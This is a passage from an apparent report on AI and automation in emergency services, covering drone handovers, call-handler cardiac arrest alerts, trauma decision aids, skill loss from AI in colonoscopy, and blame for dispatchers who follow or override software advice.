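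3. She backs away from the smoke and notices that one wall is much hotter than it was on the last circuit. She tells the commander and stays to watch it.
4. When she is ready to hand back control, the screen shows the route the drone would take from its new position and the part of the building it has not yet filmed. She moves the route further from the smoke and confirms it.
5. The screen shows that the software is flying again, and the drone sets off.

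The first message gives a reason, a deadline and what will happen if Mai does nothing. This default is essential because she may be talking to the commander and miss the warning. Ten seconds may also be too short for someone who has been studying a wall to work out where the drone is and what is around it. Climbing must therefore be safe even if nobody responds. It would not be safe with a helicopter overhead, so the commander or pilot should be able to set a different default beforehand.

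Handing control back to the drone needs as much care. If the drone resumed its old route, it could fly back into the smoke. Mai might also assume it was still watching the hot wall when it had moved on. Showing her the new route lets her correct the first problem. To fix the second, she would need a way to mark the wall so that the drone returned to it.

Frequent handovers could cancel out the benefit of automation. If the drone needed help every minute, Mai would be better off flying it herself, because she would know where it was. A trial should measure how well the drone flies between handovers, but also how many handovers there are and how long pilots take to regain their bearings.

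### Demonstrations and makers' accounts

Drones have also done well in more controlled settings. Boonyard and colleagues cite field tests in which a drone planned where to light prescribed fires, which crews start deliberately to manage land. It chose safe flight paths and adjusted them as conditions changed. However, crews can choose the day and prepare the ground for a prescribed fire, which they cannot do for a wildfire.

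They also cite an account by the drone manufacturer DJI of thermal mapping at a chemical factory fire in Thailand. The account may be accurate, and it can show that crews found a use for the drone, but a manufacturer has little reason to publish cases where its drone went unused or captured only smoke. A fire service deciding whether to buy drones would learn more from a log of every call-out, including flights that gave the commander no new information.

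### Would more robots help?

Some engineers want to send many robots at once, as a swarm. Each robot follows simple rules and reacts to those nearby, so the group can cover an area without anyone steering each robot. Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues discussed this idea with 23 people from three fire and rescue services in Britain and Spain (*Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, 2020). The participants answered the same questionnaire before and after hearing about swarms and discussing several imagined uses.

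The number of them who thought many robots would be more useful than a few or only one rose from three beforehand to ten afterwards. They liked the idea that a swarm could search several rooms at once and carry on if one robot failed. Drawing on practical experience, they also suggested that robots could relay messages inside buildings, where radio is often poor, and light the way out for firefighters, who can get lost when suffering from heat stress.

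The sessions may have influenced these answers, since the researchers who presented the idea were developing swarms themselves. Even so, fewer participants thought robots would be useful for putting out fires after the session than before it. More than half chose information-gathering tasks, such as finding victims and mapping a building, and 15 preferred semi-autonomous robots. They also wanted robots that were quick to set up, stayed out of the crew's way, sent only relevant information and kept timestamped records for later investigations.

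Swarms make interpretation harder. If each search robot needs two people, a swarm of 20 would need 40, which is more than a fire service can provide. The robots would therefore have to select which pictures were worth showing, and that takes the kind of understanding that *Up from the Rubble* identifies as the main obstacle to autonomy. A swarm is easier to justify for simple jobs that don't require people to watch video from every robot, such as relaying radio messages or measuring temperature in many rooms.

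The firefighters were also wary of letting robots change the scene. They gave the example of a robot that opens a window, lets in air and makes the fire worse. A robot could also let in air by pushing open a door to look for a victim, so a rule against opening windows would not be enough. Firefighters learn to think about where the air will go before they open anything. A crew further inside would feel the extra heat before anyone noticed it on the swarm's map.

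## Do AI decision aids improve responders' decisions?

A decision aid affects an emergency response only when a person acts on its advice. An accurate aid can therefore fail to improve the response, and a responder who uses one may do worse than the software would have done alone.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a paramedic and a program each judge whether 100 patients have a particular condition. The paramedic is correct for 85 patients, the program for 90, and both for 78.

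| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Paramedic right | 78 | 7 |
| Paramedic wrong | 12 | 3 |

Assume that when the two agree, the paramedic keeps that answer. The result then depends on the 19 patients they disagree about. If the paramedic settles a share *s* of those disagreements correctly, the number of right answers is

*T* = 78 + 19*s*

Beating the program's 90 requires *s* to exceed 12/19, or about 63 per cent, while beating the paramedic's own 85 requires it to exceed only 7/19, or about 37 per cent. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would give 87.5 on average, better than the paramedic alone but worse than the program.

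Always trusting the program gives 90, so the pair can do better only if the paramedic can sometimes tell when the program is wrong. The paramedic may have information the program lacks, such as what is in the pill bottles by the bed.

A better program makes this harder. If the program were right about 95 patients, including 82 the paramedic also got right, only the paramedic would be right about 3 and only the program about 13. To match the program's 95, the paramedic would have to settle 13 of those 16 disagreements correctly, or 81 per cent.

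This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but in emergency work they seldom are. This makes the best-known trial of a decision aid for call handlers harder to interpret.

### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a decision aid on real emergency calls in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. The software transcribed each conversation and, every second, recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything the caller and call handler had said so far. Once the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous warning could appear on the handler's screen.

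The handlers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the warning, but if they accepted it they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. For a random half of the flagged calls, the system withheld the warning and recorded when it would have appeared. The researchers used Denmark's cardiac arrest registry to find out which patients had been in arrest.

| | Warning shown (318 arrests) | Warning withheld (336 arrests) |
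|---|---|---|
| Handler recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Handler began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The warning seems to have had almost no influence on handlers. Those who saw it recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the warning appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who did not see it.

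The software itself worked about as well as it had on recorded calls. Across all the calls it processed, it flagged 85 per cent of the arrests, while the handlers recognised 77.5 per cent. (It missed a quarter of the calls altogether because the servers were too small.)

The trial could still have missed a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues chose its size to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which was impossible because the handlers already recognised 90.5 per cent of these arrests without help. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true effect between 2 points worse and 7 points better. The same handlers took calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the warnings and done better on calls without them.

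### Why the handlers ignored the warnings

Blomberg and colleagues think they should have trained the handlers more. The software also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out. A handler who saw the warning could not tell which of the caller's words had set it off.

False alarms probably mattered more. Of the 5,242 flagged calls in the trial, 4,283 were not cardiac arrests. Handlers still sent a full cardiac arrest response to most of these, but they sent a lesser response to 1,519. Handlers in the two groups also failed to recognise 54 real arrests. Following the warning would therefore have changed the response in roughly 1,570 calls. The change would have been right in only about one in 29 of them, so handlers who learned from experience to discount the warnings had good reason to.

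The handlers made fewer mistakes in total than the software. The software is better only if missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an unneeded ambulance. That is a reasonable view, but the service never told the handlers how many false alarms it would accept to find one more arrest.

The handlers also tended to miss the arrests that the software missed. They recognised more than 90 per cent of the arrests it flagged, but only 77.5 per cent of all arrests. The trial did not include the arrests that the software missed, so it can't show whether handlers who get used to warnings become less alert when none appears.

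Software that helped handlers get frightened callers to start compressions might have helped more patients than software that helped handlers recognise the arrest. When handlers saw the warning, they still missed 22 arrests, but in about 90 other cases they recognised the arrest and gave no instructions for compressions, sometimes because the caller could not reach the patient.

Speech recognition has improved since 2019, so a current system might raise fewer false alarms. But a handler who has already formed an opinion would still have to be willing to change it in response to an alert.

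### Recommendations in the trauma room

In a more recent experiment, an aid did help clinicians decide how to treat injured children, though less than it could have. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) from six American health systems. Twenty-two were doctors still in specialist training. Each participant watched 12 short videos based on real cases, in which a voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the findings of the examination. Participants had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed a neurosurgical procedure.

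Three of the videos came with no aid. Three came with a display that collected the vital signs and findings as the voice read them out. The other six had the same display and, once the voice had finished, a risk estimate and a recommendation on each decision. The display used no real AI. The researchers wrote the recommendations and made a quarter of them wrong. They told the participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often it would.

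| Aid | Correct, if settled while the voice was speaking | Correct, if settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information only | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no aid (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone did not significantly change the odds. The difference between the two aids was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that adding recommendations worked better than information alone.

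In the notation used earlier, *H* was about 56, *M* was 75 and *T* was about 66. The aid helped the participants but did not produce complementarity, because they would have scored higher by following every recommendation.

The published counts include 66 decisions in which a participant had chosen the wrong answer and the display then recommended the right one. The participant switched in only 15 of them. In another 31, the participant had the right answer and the display recommended the wrong one, and only two participants switched. Participants settled 44 of these 97 disagreements correctly, or 45 per cent, whereas following the display every time would have settled 68 per cent correctly. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the participants' main fault was rejecting correct recommendations rather than relying too much on the display.

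It is less clear why the recommendations helped. Answers that participants settled before the recommendation appeared were already more accurate than those in the information-only videos, although the display was identical up to that point. This is partly because people who corrected a wrong answer afterwards count in the last column, which removes their wrong answers from the earlier group. Chance may explain some of the remaining difference. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations, though it should have if people gained mainly by copying good advice.

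One emergency physician said that a recommendation they disagreed with was useful even when wrong "because it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found the same experience "discomfiting". Twelve of the participants said they ignored the recommendations.

The participants also rated the information display as more effective than no aid, although it produced no significant improvement. A fire or ambulance service that chose an aid by asking staff which one they found helpful could easily choose an ineffective one.

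### The wider evidence

The result fits a pattern across many other tasks. In the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

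An expert who is better than a decision aid at a task probably also has a good idea of when to overrule it. A novice who is worse than the aid needs it more but is less able to spot its mistakes. The novice can still improve a great deal by using it, which may be all that matters to a patient with an inexperienced medic, but the novice and the aid together will probably do worse than the aid alone.

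An average over 106 experiments is not enough to predict how a decision aid will work in an ambulance. Few participants in such experiments have ever had to make the decision for real, and the experimenter usually gives the person and the AI the same information. A paramedic can see and touch the patient, which should help in settling disagreements with the aid, but has less time to settle them.

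### Time pressure and the timing of advice

Under time pressure, people tend to stay with whichever answer came first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments that show this. Rastogi and colleagues gave people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and when it was wrong, those with more time were more likely to move far enough away from it. Cao and colleagues showed people the AI's recommendation after they had made their own decision, and those with more time were more likely to give up their answer and accept the recommendation.

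Haste can therefore lead people to rely too much on AI advice they see before forming their own judgment, and to wrongly reject advice they see afterwards. Hou and colleagues similarly conclude from the research that people rely on AI more if they have had little time to look at the case before seeing its advice, and judge the advice better if they have time after seeing it.

Advice given after the responder has looked at the case can come too late to affect the decision. In about half the decisions in the trauma experiment, participants chose their first answer before they had heard any of the examination findings. They later changed only 11 per cent of their answers. In a third of the decisions for which the display had a correct recommendation ready, they had moved on to the next patient before it appeared.

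Early advice is based on less information, but it can save time, which may justify some risk of overreliance. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, which Mastrianni and colleagues also describe, people under time pressure answered faster when the AI's advice came before their own decision, with about the same accuracy. None of these three experiments tested experts, though. The tasks included predicting students' results, estimating counts and choosing medicines, so a trauma surgeon may respond differently.

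Some designers require people to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. This makes people less likely to accept its recommendations, but Mastrianni and colleagues report that it does so whether the recommendations are right or wrong. In the paramedic example, it would help with the 7 patients that only the paramedic gets right and do harm with the 12 that only the program gets right. Users also find such systems less useful.

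Decision aids for call handlers might work better if they suggested a question for the caller instead of giving a conclusion. The Copenhagen warning appeared after 83 seconds on average, when many handlers probably had an opinion already, and their options were to send a full response or ignore the warning. Asking whether the patient's chest is rising steadily would take a few seconds. Unlike a percentage on the screen, the caller's answer would also give the handler new evidence for resolving a disagreement with the aid.

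### Do explanations help?

Experiments have found mixed effects from giving people the reasons for a recommendation. In some of the studies that Mastrianni and colleagues review, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but in others they made people follow the system more. Explanations can also increase clinicians' confidence in a system even when the clinicians think the explanations are poor.

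The kind of explanation may account for some of this. One common kind lists the facts that counted most in the prediction, such as low blood pressure. Another describes what would have changed it, for example that the software would not have recommended a transfusion if the blood pressure had been normal. Difficulty matters too, because people are more willing to make the effort to read an explanation when the task is hard or much depends on the answer.

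Responders need an explanation they can check in a second or two. Emergency physicians in one study worried that they would not have time to closely read the published evidence for or against a recommendation. If the Copenhagen software had displayed the caller's words that most raised its estimate, an experienced handler could immediately have recognised, for example, that "he's sort of snoring" might describe the gasping of a patient in arrest, or dismissed a warning based on "he's dead tired". Nobody tested this in the trial, and with some models it is hard to identify which words mattered.

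### Scans and ventilators for medics

Ultrasound is a natural place to look for benefits to less experienced responders. In a trauma scan called FAST, the operator moves a probe over the body to look for fluid that may be blood from an internal injury. *AI support for FAST ascites detection* explains that clinicians without formal training are often slower and less accurate than skilled operators at finding this fluid. The operator has to get a clear view and then interpret it, and software can help with either step.

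Results are mixed on whether AI guidance helps users get the right ultrasound view. *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices* (Chiu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared novices with and without AI guidance. According to AuntMinnie's *AI could improve image quality of FAST exams*, the 30 participants included ten emergency medical technicians, and none had performed an ultrasound before. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of such tools, reports that AI guidance has been associated with better trauma images from novices.

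In *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) found no such gain. They asked 14 novices and ten emergency medicine residents to record one of the standard ultrasound views on three people, with and without software that labelled the organs and graded the image. The novices had received a little ultrasound training at medical school, so they may have had less to gain than complete beginners. Labels and grades also don't show the operator which way to tilt the probe, which is somatic knowledge, so an operator whose hand is in the wrong place may learn only that the image is bad.

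According to the review, most studies of these tools have experts judge whether the image is adequate, but medics need the image to make decisions such as which hospital to go to. Chiu and colleagues mention an earlier study in which scanning before arrival was associated with a change of hospital for 22 per cent of patients. A trial of an AI aid for medics should measure whether it leads to more correct changes of hospital, and how often a false reading needlessly sends a patient on a longer journey.

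Seck (2026) reports in *Marine Corps fast-tracks AI-powered ultrasounds, blood coolers to battlefield* that the US Marine Corps is speeding up its purchase of a portable AI-powered ultrasound for use at triage points. The urgency is understandable because a medic at the front may have no specialist to ask, but the purchase doesn't show that medics make better decisions with the device.

MedPath's *Conversational AI in Tactical Casualty Care* describes a trial of a language model, GPT-4, in which 30 Czech combat medics choose ventilator settings for simulated casualties. Each medic treats ten casualties and, according to Syfrah, may consult the model on five of them. The entry describes improvement in the medics' decisions as a hypothesis, although the trial's title presents it as a fact. To test for complementarity, the researchers would also need to score the settings that the model chooses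 by itself.

### Systems that firefighters have but do not use

An incident commander can leave a decision aid switched off, whereas participants in an experiment can hardly avoid it. *Which Factors Govern the Use of Emergency Response Information Systems* (Weidinger, Schlauderer and Overhage, 2022) reports that firefighters' intentions to use such a system are a poor guide to whether they will use it. Standard models of why people accept technology predict those intentions reasonably well but explain actual use only weakly.

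To find out why, one of the three researchers observed his own volunteer fire department in Haßfurt, a German town of 13,500 people, for several years while it introduced new command software. The software displayed the units at the scene, the chain of command and a map of the incident. It made no recommendations, and someone had to type in all the information.

Haßfurt solved that problem by giving the job to a separate operator. Its new command vehicle goes to every incident with the incident commander, an assistant and the operator, who stays with the vehicle to run the software, look things up and keep the log. The department gave the operator a short priority list of required tasks, such as keeping in touch with the control centre, rather than an exact procedure. Other tasks are optional or done on request. Weidinger and colleagues think firefighters need this flexibility because incidents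 vary so much. The department had dealt, for example, with a car standing on its nose and with exotic scorpions in a burning flat.

This evidence comes from one department, and the observer was a member of it who may have wanted the project to succeed. Still, the arrangement could plausibly help crews like those in Merseyside, who complained that they had no time to read site records on the way to a fire. But it requires a third person, which a trial of the software alone would not reveal, and a department that can't spare one may get little from the same system.

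Larger departments are trying more ambitious aids. According to Richio's *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department* (2024), the department planned to deploy an AI-enhanced personnel-tracking system during 2024. The firefighters he interviewed wanted the department to start slowly, show that each system was valuable and leave decisions with people. To show that a system was valuable, the department would need to log how often commanders looked at it, what they changed as a result and whether the change was right.

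### Should the machine ever decide alone?

If people decide badly when they disagree with a better machine, one remedy is to let the machine decide. The Copenhagen figures give this idea some support. Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every warning had led to a full response. The service would have recognised the 54 missed arrests, and in the group that saw the warnings it would have recognised the other arrests 20 seconds sooner on average. But it would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 per cent.

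That is about 28 extra emergency responses for each additional arrest. A city with spare ambulances might accept this, but where patients already wait, some of those responses would delay help for someone else. The physicians' vehicles are even scarcer than ambulances.

The software could do this without replacing the handler. It could be allowed to send help but not to withhold it. The handler would stay on the line, cancel the response if the patient turned out to be sitting up and talking, and still be able to catch the arrests that the software missed, which were 15 per cent of the total.

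This is only a calculation, and it assumes that the service gains the full benefit of recognising an arrest as soon as the software flags it. If the handler doesn't believe the warning, automatic dispatch would still send an ambulance sooner, but nobody would ask the caller to start compressions, so the service would gain only part of the benefit.

A convincing test would assign flagged calls at random to three arrangements: the handler alone, the handler with a warning, and automatic dispatch with a handler who can cancel. It would record the time to the first chest compression, the time to the ambulance's arrival, and any delays to other patients. Researchers should separately check how the software performs with callers who have strong accents or speak little of the local language, since a good average could hide many missed cardiac arrests among them.

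Survival would be the best outcome to measure, but that would require a very large trial. The handlers failed to recognise about 8 per cent of the flagged arrests. If automatic dispatch saved one in ten of those patients, and survival is normally 10 per cent, survival would rise to 10.8 per cent. Detecting that increase reliably would take more than 20,000 arrests in each group, and the Copenhagen trial collected 654 in 16 months. Unless many cities took part, researchers would have to measure the time to the first compression and infer the effect on survival from that.

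Some triage decisions have no agreed right answer, so no score can show that a machine makes them clearly better. In October 2025, British government scientists used the methods of DARPA's In the Moment programme to test whether military medics would delegate such decisions. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants judged a "medic" who either shared their priorities or did not, such as whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first. They learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI.

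Hiding this kept their feelings about AI from affecting the answers, but it also means the trial can't show whether they would knowingly delegate triage to a machine.

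## How can responders stay skilled and accountable as machines take on more?

A medic who leaves triage to a machine may have to take over when the machine stops working or cannot handle a case. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this is hard because by then the person is out of practice.

### Less practice, harder cases

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

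An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring an automatic system may start to overshoot too. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual then.

The operator also needs to know what has been happening. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this. A call handler who takes over from a voice agent three minutes into a call can read the transcript, but has not heard changes in the caller's breathing.

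Bainbridge also worried that the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Voice agents on non-emergency lines could cause the same problem in a control room. New handlers can practise on calls about noisy parties and abandoned cars, but if software takes those calls, they have to learn on the difficult ones.

### Watching for rare failures

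People are poor at watching a machine that seldom goes wrong. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice if it stops working.

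In a 1995 navigation experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people who had relied on an expert system took longer to decide what to do after it failed. The delay was associated with poorer situation awareness. People who had kept more control over decisions while the system worked were more aware of the situation.

Bainbridge thought that some monitoring was impossible even for an alert person. If dispatch software compares the travel times of 40 ambulances in a second, the dispatcher cannot repeat the calculation and can only judge whether the answer looks reasonable. That judgement is a weak check if the service bought the software because its choices were better than the dispatcher's. The dispatcher can still catch mistakes by using information the software lacks, such as a report that a bridge closed an hour ago.

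### Skill loss among endoscopists

The most direct measurements of skill loss from AI come from studying doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 of these doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 examinations.

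In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It ran on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided examinations in the three months before and after it arrived. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

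A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations, first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

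| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days without it |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after its removal |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after its removal |

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that its effect on unaided work may wear off once doctors stop using it. The effect would then be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, which is plausible for doctors with decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment where endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on, and another where people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

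But the Polish fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The study covered 795 examinations from before the software arrived and 1,382 from after. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

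The Norwegian trial is not conclusive either. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors did their last examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study.

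Trials of decision aids should also record how well people did before they had the aid. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the software arrived. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the software and 22.4 per cent without it. Comparing only the two later figures would show a gain, even though both were below the original rate. In the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest warnings, the same handlers took calls with and without the warning, so a trial like that should include the earlier measurement too.

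### From the clinic to the control room

An endoscopist repeats one visual task several times a day, with software doing part of it. The nearest equivalent in emergency work is a drone pilot searching video for missing people while software marks warm shapes. The pilot may get used to looking only where the marks appear, which becomes a problem if the software fails. Call handlers whose software warns them of cardiac arrest are in a similar position, except that they listen instead of look.

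The studies apply less to incident commanders, because a drone replaces little of the heat, sound and crew reports they use to read a fire. However, commanders attend far fewer serious fires than endoscopists do examinations, so they will have fewer chances to recover any skill that fades.

Some loss of unaided skill may be worth accepting. Suppose call handlers who have never had an aid recognise 80 of 100 cardiac arrests. With the aid they recognise 88, but once they are used to it they recognise only 70 when it is down. If a share *u* of the arrests occur while the aid is down, the average gain per 100 arrests is

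8(1 − *u*) − 10*u* = 8 − 18*u*

The gain is positive as long as *u* is below 44 per cent. With *u* at 1 per cent, the service recognises nearly eight more arrests in every hundred, and it would be wrong to reject the aid just to protect the handlers' unaided skill. These figures are invented. The average can also mislead, because a storm that cuts the network may bring many more calls. The service should therefore plan for how handlers perform during such a storm as well as on average.

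### Keeping in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At one plant, the night staff switched to manual control without permission whenever no manager was there.

The Polish study suggests that working without the aid may not be enough. After the software arrived, doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the study without it, but their detection rate fell, for whatever reason. Endoscopists who miss a growth don't usually find out that day. Practice without an aid is more likely to preserve skill if people learn the right answer soon afterwards. A control room could play a handler the first minute of an old call, ask for a decision and then reveal what the ambulance crew found. The calls should exercise judgements that matter, since police handlers gain nothing by practising their recall of log types.

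Responders keep practising during real work if they give their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Experiments have found that this order makes people reject good and bad advice alike, so it can reduce accuracy in the short term. Budzyń and colleagues name such techniques among possible remedies for skill loss but did not test them. A service could try this on calls where a delay of a few seconds does no harm, then check after six months whether the call handlers who took part do better without the aid than their colleagues.

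**Simulated failures** let people practise taking over. According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator is enough to teach how a system behaves, but teaching fast reactions requires a realistic one. Trainers can only simulate failures they have thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. She also warns against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

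In a fire service exercise, the trainer might freeze the drone's map without telling the commander, then record how long the commander takes to notice and what orders go out in the meantime. Repeating the exercise a few months later with a different fault, such as a swapped radio label, would help to show whether people had learned to check for faults in general or only in the map.

Designers can make these failures easier to notice. Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" and to report unusual corrections while they can still compensate. A map could turn grey when its data is more than a minute old, and an aid that has lost its connection could show which functions still work. A steady green light is less useful because people stop noticing it.

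The most important functions should also work offline. The clinicians in the American ambulance study worried about lost connections, and London's dispatchers had to go back to pen and paper in 1992. Control rooms need to rehearse with paper, because it only helps people who still know how to use it. Bainbridge thought that when a failure leaves only seconds to react, even a skilled person would be too slow, and the response had to be automatic. For example, a drone that loses its position near a wall should stop by itself and then alert its pilot.

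Bainbridge argued for these measures from industrial experience and did not test them in experiments. They also take staff time, which many services buy automation to save. Operators may need the most training on the systems that fail least often, because they get the least practice with real failures.

### Aids that teach

In the Norwegian trial, the software helped less experienced doctors find polyps while they used it, but the trial does not show that they learned from it. They found polyps in 39.5 per cent of examinations with the software, compared with 31.9 per cent before. Most of that gain seemed to remain after the software was removed, but after adjustment for differences between the patients, the remaining gain was close to zero.

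A smaller Polish study had more favourable results. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with detection software later performed better on quality measures than those who learned without it. They reviewed past work by only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain much of the result.

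If an aid shows the answer immediately, beginners may learn to wait for it. The aid would probably teach them more if it let them decide first and then showed what they had missed. This could give call handlers the feedback they seldom get from real calls.

Aids might also preserve some of what retiring staff know. The early signs of a heart attack that the paramedics recognised went into a training video, and the same cues could go into software that prompts a new medic to look at a patient's colour. An experienced officer could record commentary on footage of old fires before leaving. Beginners who learn the cues this way still need practice in recognising them, as with the feel of a spongy roof, but a partial record is well worth having if the knowledge would otherwise be lost. The record will need updating as buildings change, because cues recorded in 2026 may mislead crews in 2040.

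### Blame for following, blame for refusing

When fire staff in the Netherlands discussed a new decision aid, they worried about losing their skills and about who would take the blame. *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*, by Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx, reports on ten group discussions with 40 of them, mostly dispatchers and incident commanders. The Rotterdam-Rijnmond safety region was developing the aid, called AIDA. One part would find people in drone and body camera video, and another would use past incidents to predict which vehicles a fire needs.

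In one scenario, a building in central Rotterdam is on fire. Normal procedure is to send two vehicles, but AIDA predicts that one is enough. A new specialist, the Officer Digital Intelligence, agrees and passes the advice to the dispatcher. "If I scale down and it is nevertheless serious, then it's my fault," one participant said. Participants also expected to be blamed if they ignored information that later turned out to matter.

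| Dispatcher's choice | The fire turns out to be small | The fire turns out to be serious |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice and sends one vehicle | The second vehicle stays free for another call | People may be hurt, and the dispatcher expects the blame |
| Overrides it and sends two | The second vehicle makes a wasted trip | The dispatcher was right to override |

A dispatcher who fears blame has good reason to send two vehicles every time, and to agree if the software advises sending three. Software meant to match the number of vehicles to the fire would then only ever increase it. That may be acceptable where vehicles are plentiful, but a service that wants dispatchers to follow advice to send fewer has to decide beforehand how much risk it accepts, and defend dispatchers who stay within that limit.

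Participants also feared losing autonomy if they could no longer follow the system's reasoning. "Are you still sharp at the moment the system does something crazy?" one asked. Some dispatchers expected to feel redundant if the new specialist talked directly to the commander, but others thought they would have more time for their main work. Video could help them understand an incident but also expose them to traumatic scenes. Sending fewer vehicles went "against your sense of helping", even when the numbers supported it. Privacy came up only in the first session, when the software was to choose which staff to call in.

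*Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, asked fire staff about AI in general. They mostly expected AI to improve their physical and psychological well-being, but to harm their autonomy, identity, privacy and trust. The AIDA results are preliminary and come from staff discussing a system they had never used. Mioch and colleagues also found it hard to separate reactions to the software from reactions to the new specialist. But the American ambulance clinicians raised similar concerns about control and liability without being shown a particular product.

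### Responsibility without control

In British and American law, an employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work. An injured person would therefore usually sue the service, which might then try to recover the money from the software's maker. Dispatchers can still face discipline, an inquiry or press coverage.

English courts have set some limits on what an emergency service owes the public. In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that a fire service is not liable merely for fighting a fire badly, but is liable if it makes matters worse, as when an officer had a building's sprinklers turned off. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), it held the London Ambulance Service liable for an unexplained delay in reaching a woman with asthma after accepting the call. Many American states protect emergency services from claims unless they were grossly negligent.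 Neither English case involved AI, but a service that could not explain why its software had sent an ambulance elsewhere might struggle to defend a claim like the one in *Kent*.

Moral responsibility is harder to assign. In the Rotterdam scenario, the developers chose the data, managers decided to use the prediction, the specialist endorsed it, and the dispatcher sent the vehicle. The dispatcher acted last and is the easiest to identify. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

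A fair judgement depends on what the dispatcher could have done. If the caller had described flames at three windows and the dispatcher sent one vehicle anyway, the dispatcher had a clear reason to override the software. If the dispatcher saw only "one vehicle, 92 per cent" and had ten seconds, approving it was a formality. In that case, an inquiry should look at the managers who set up the work that way. Similarly, the chairman of the Grenfell inquiry did not blame Dowden for failing to respond to a kind of fire that nobody had trained him to expect.

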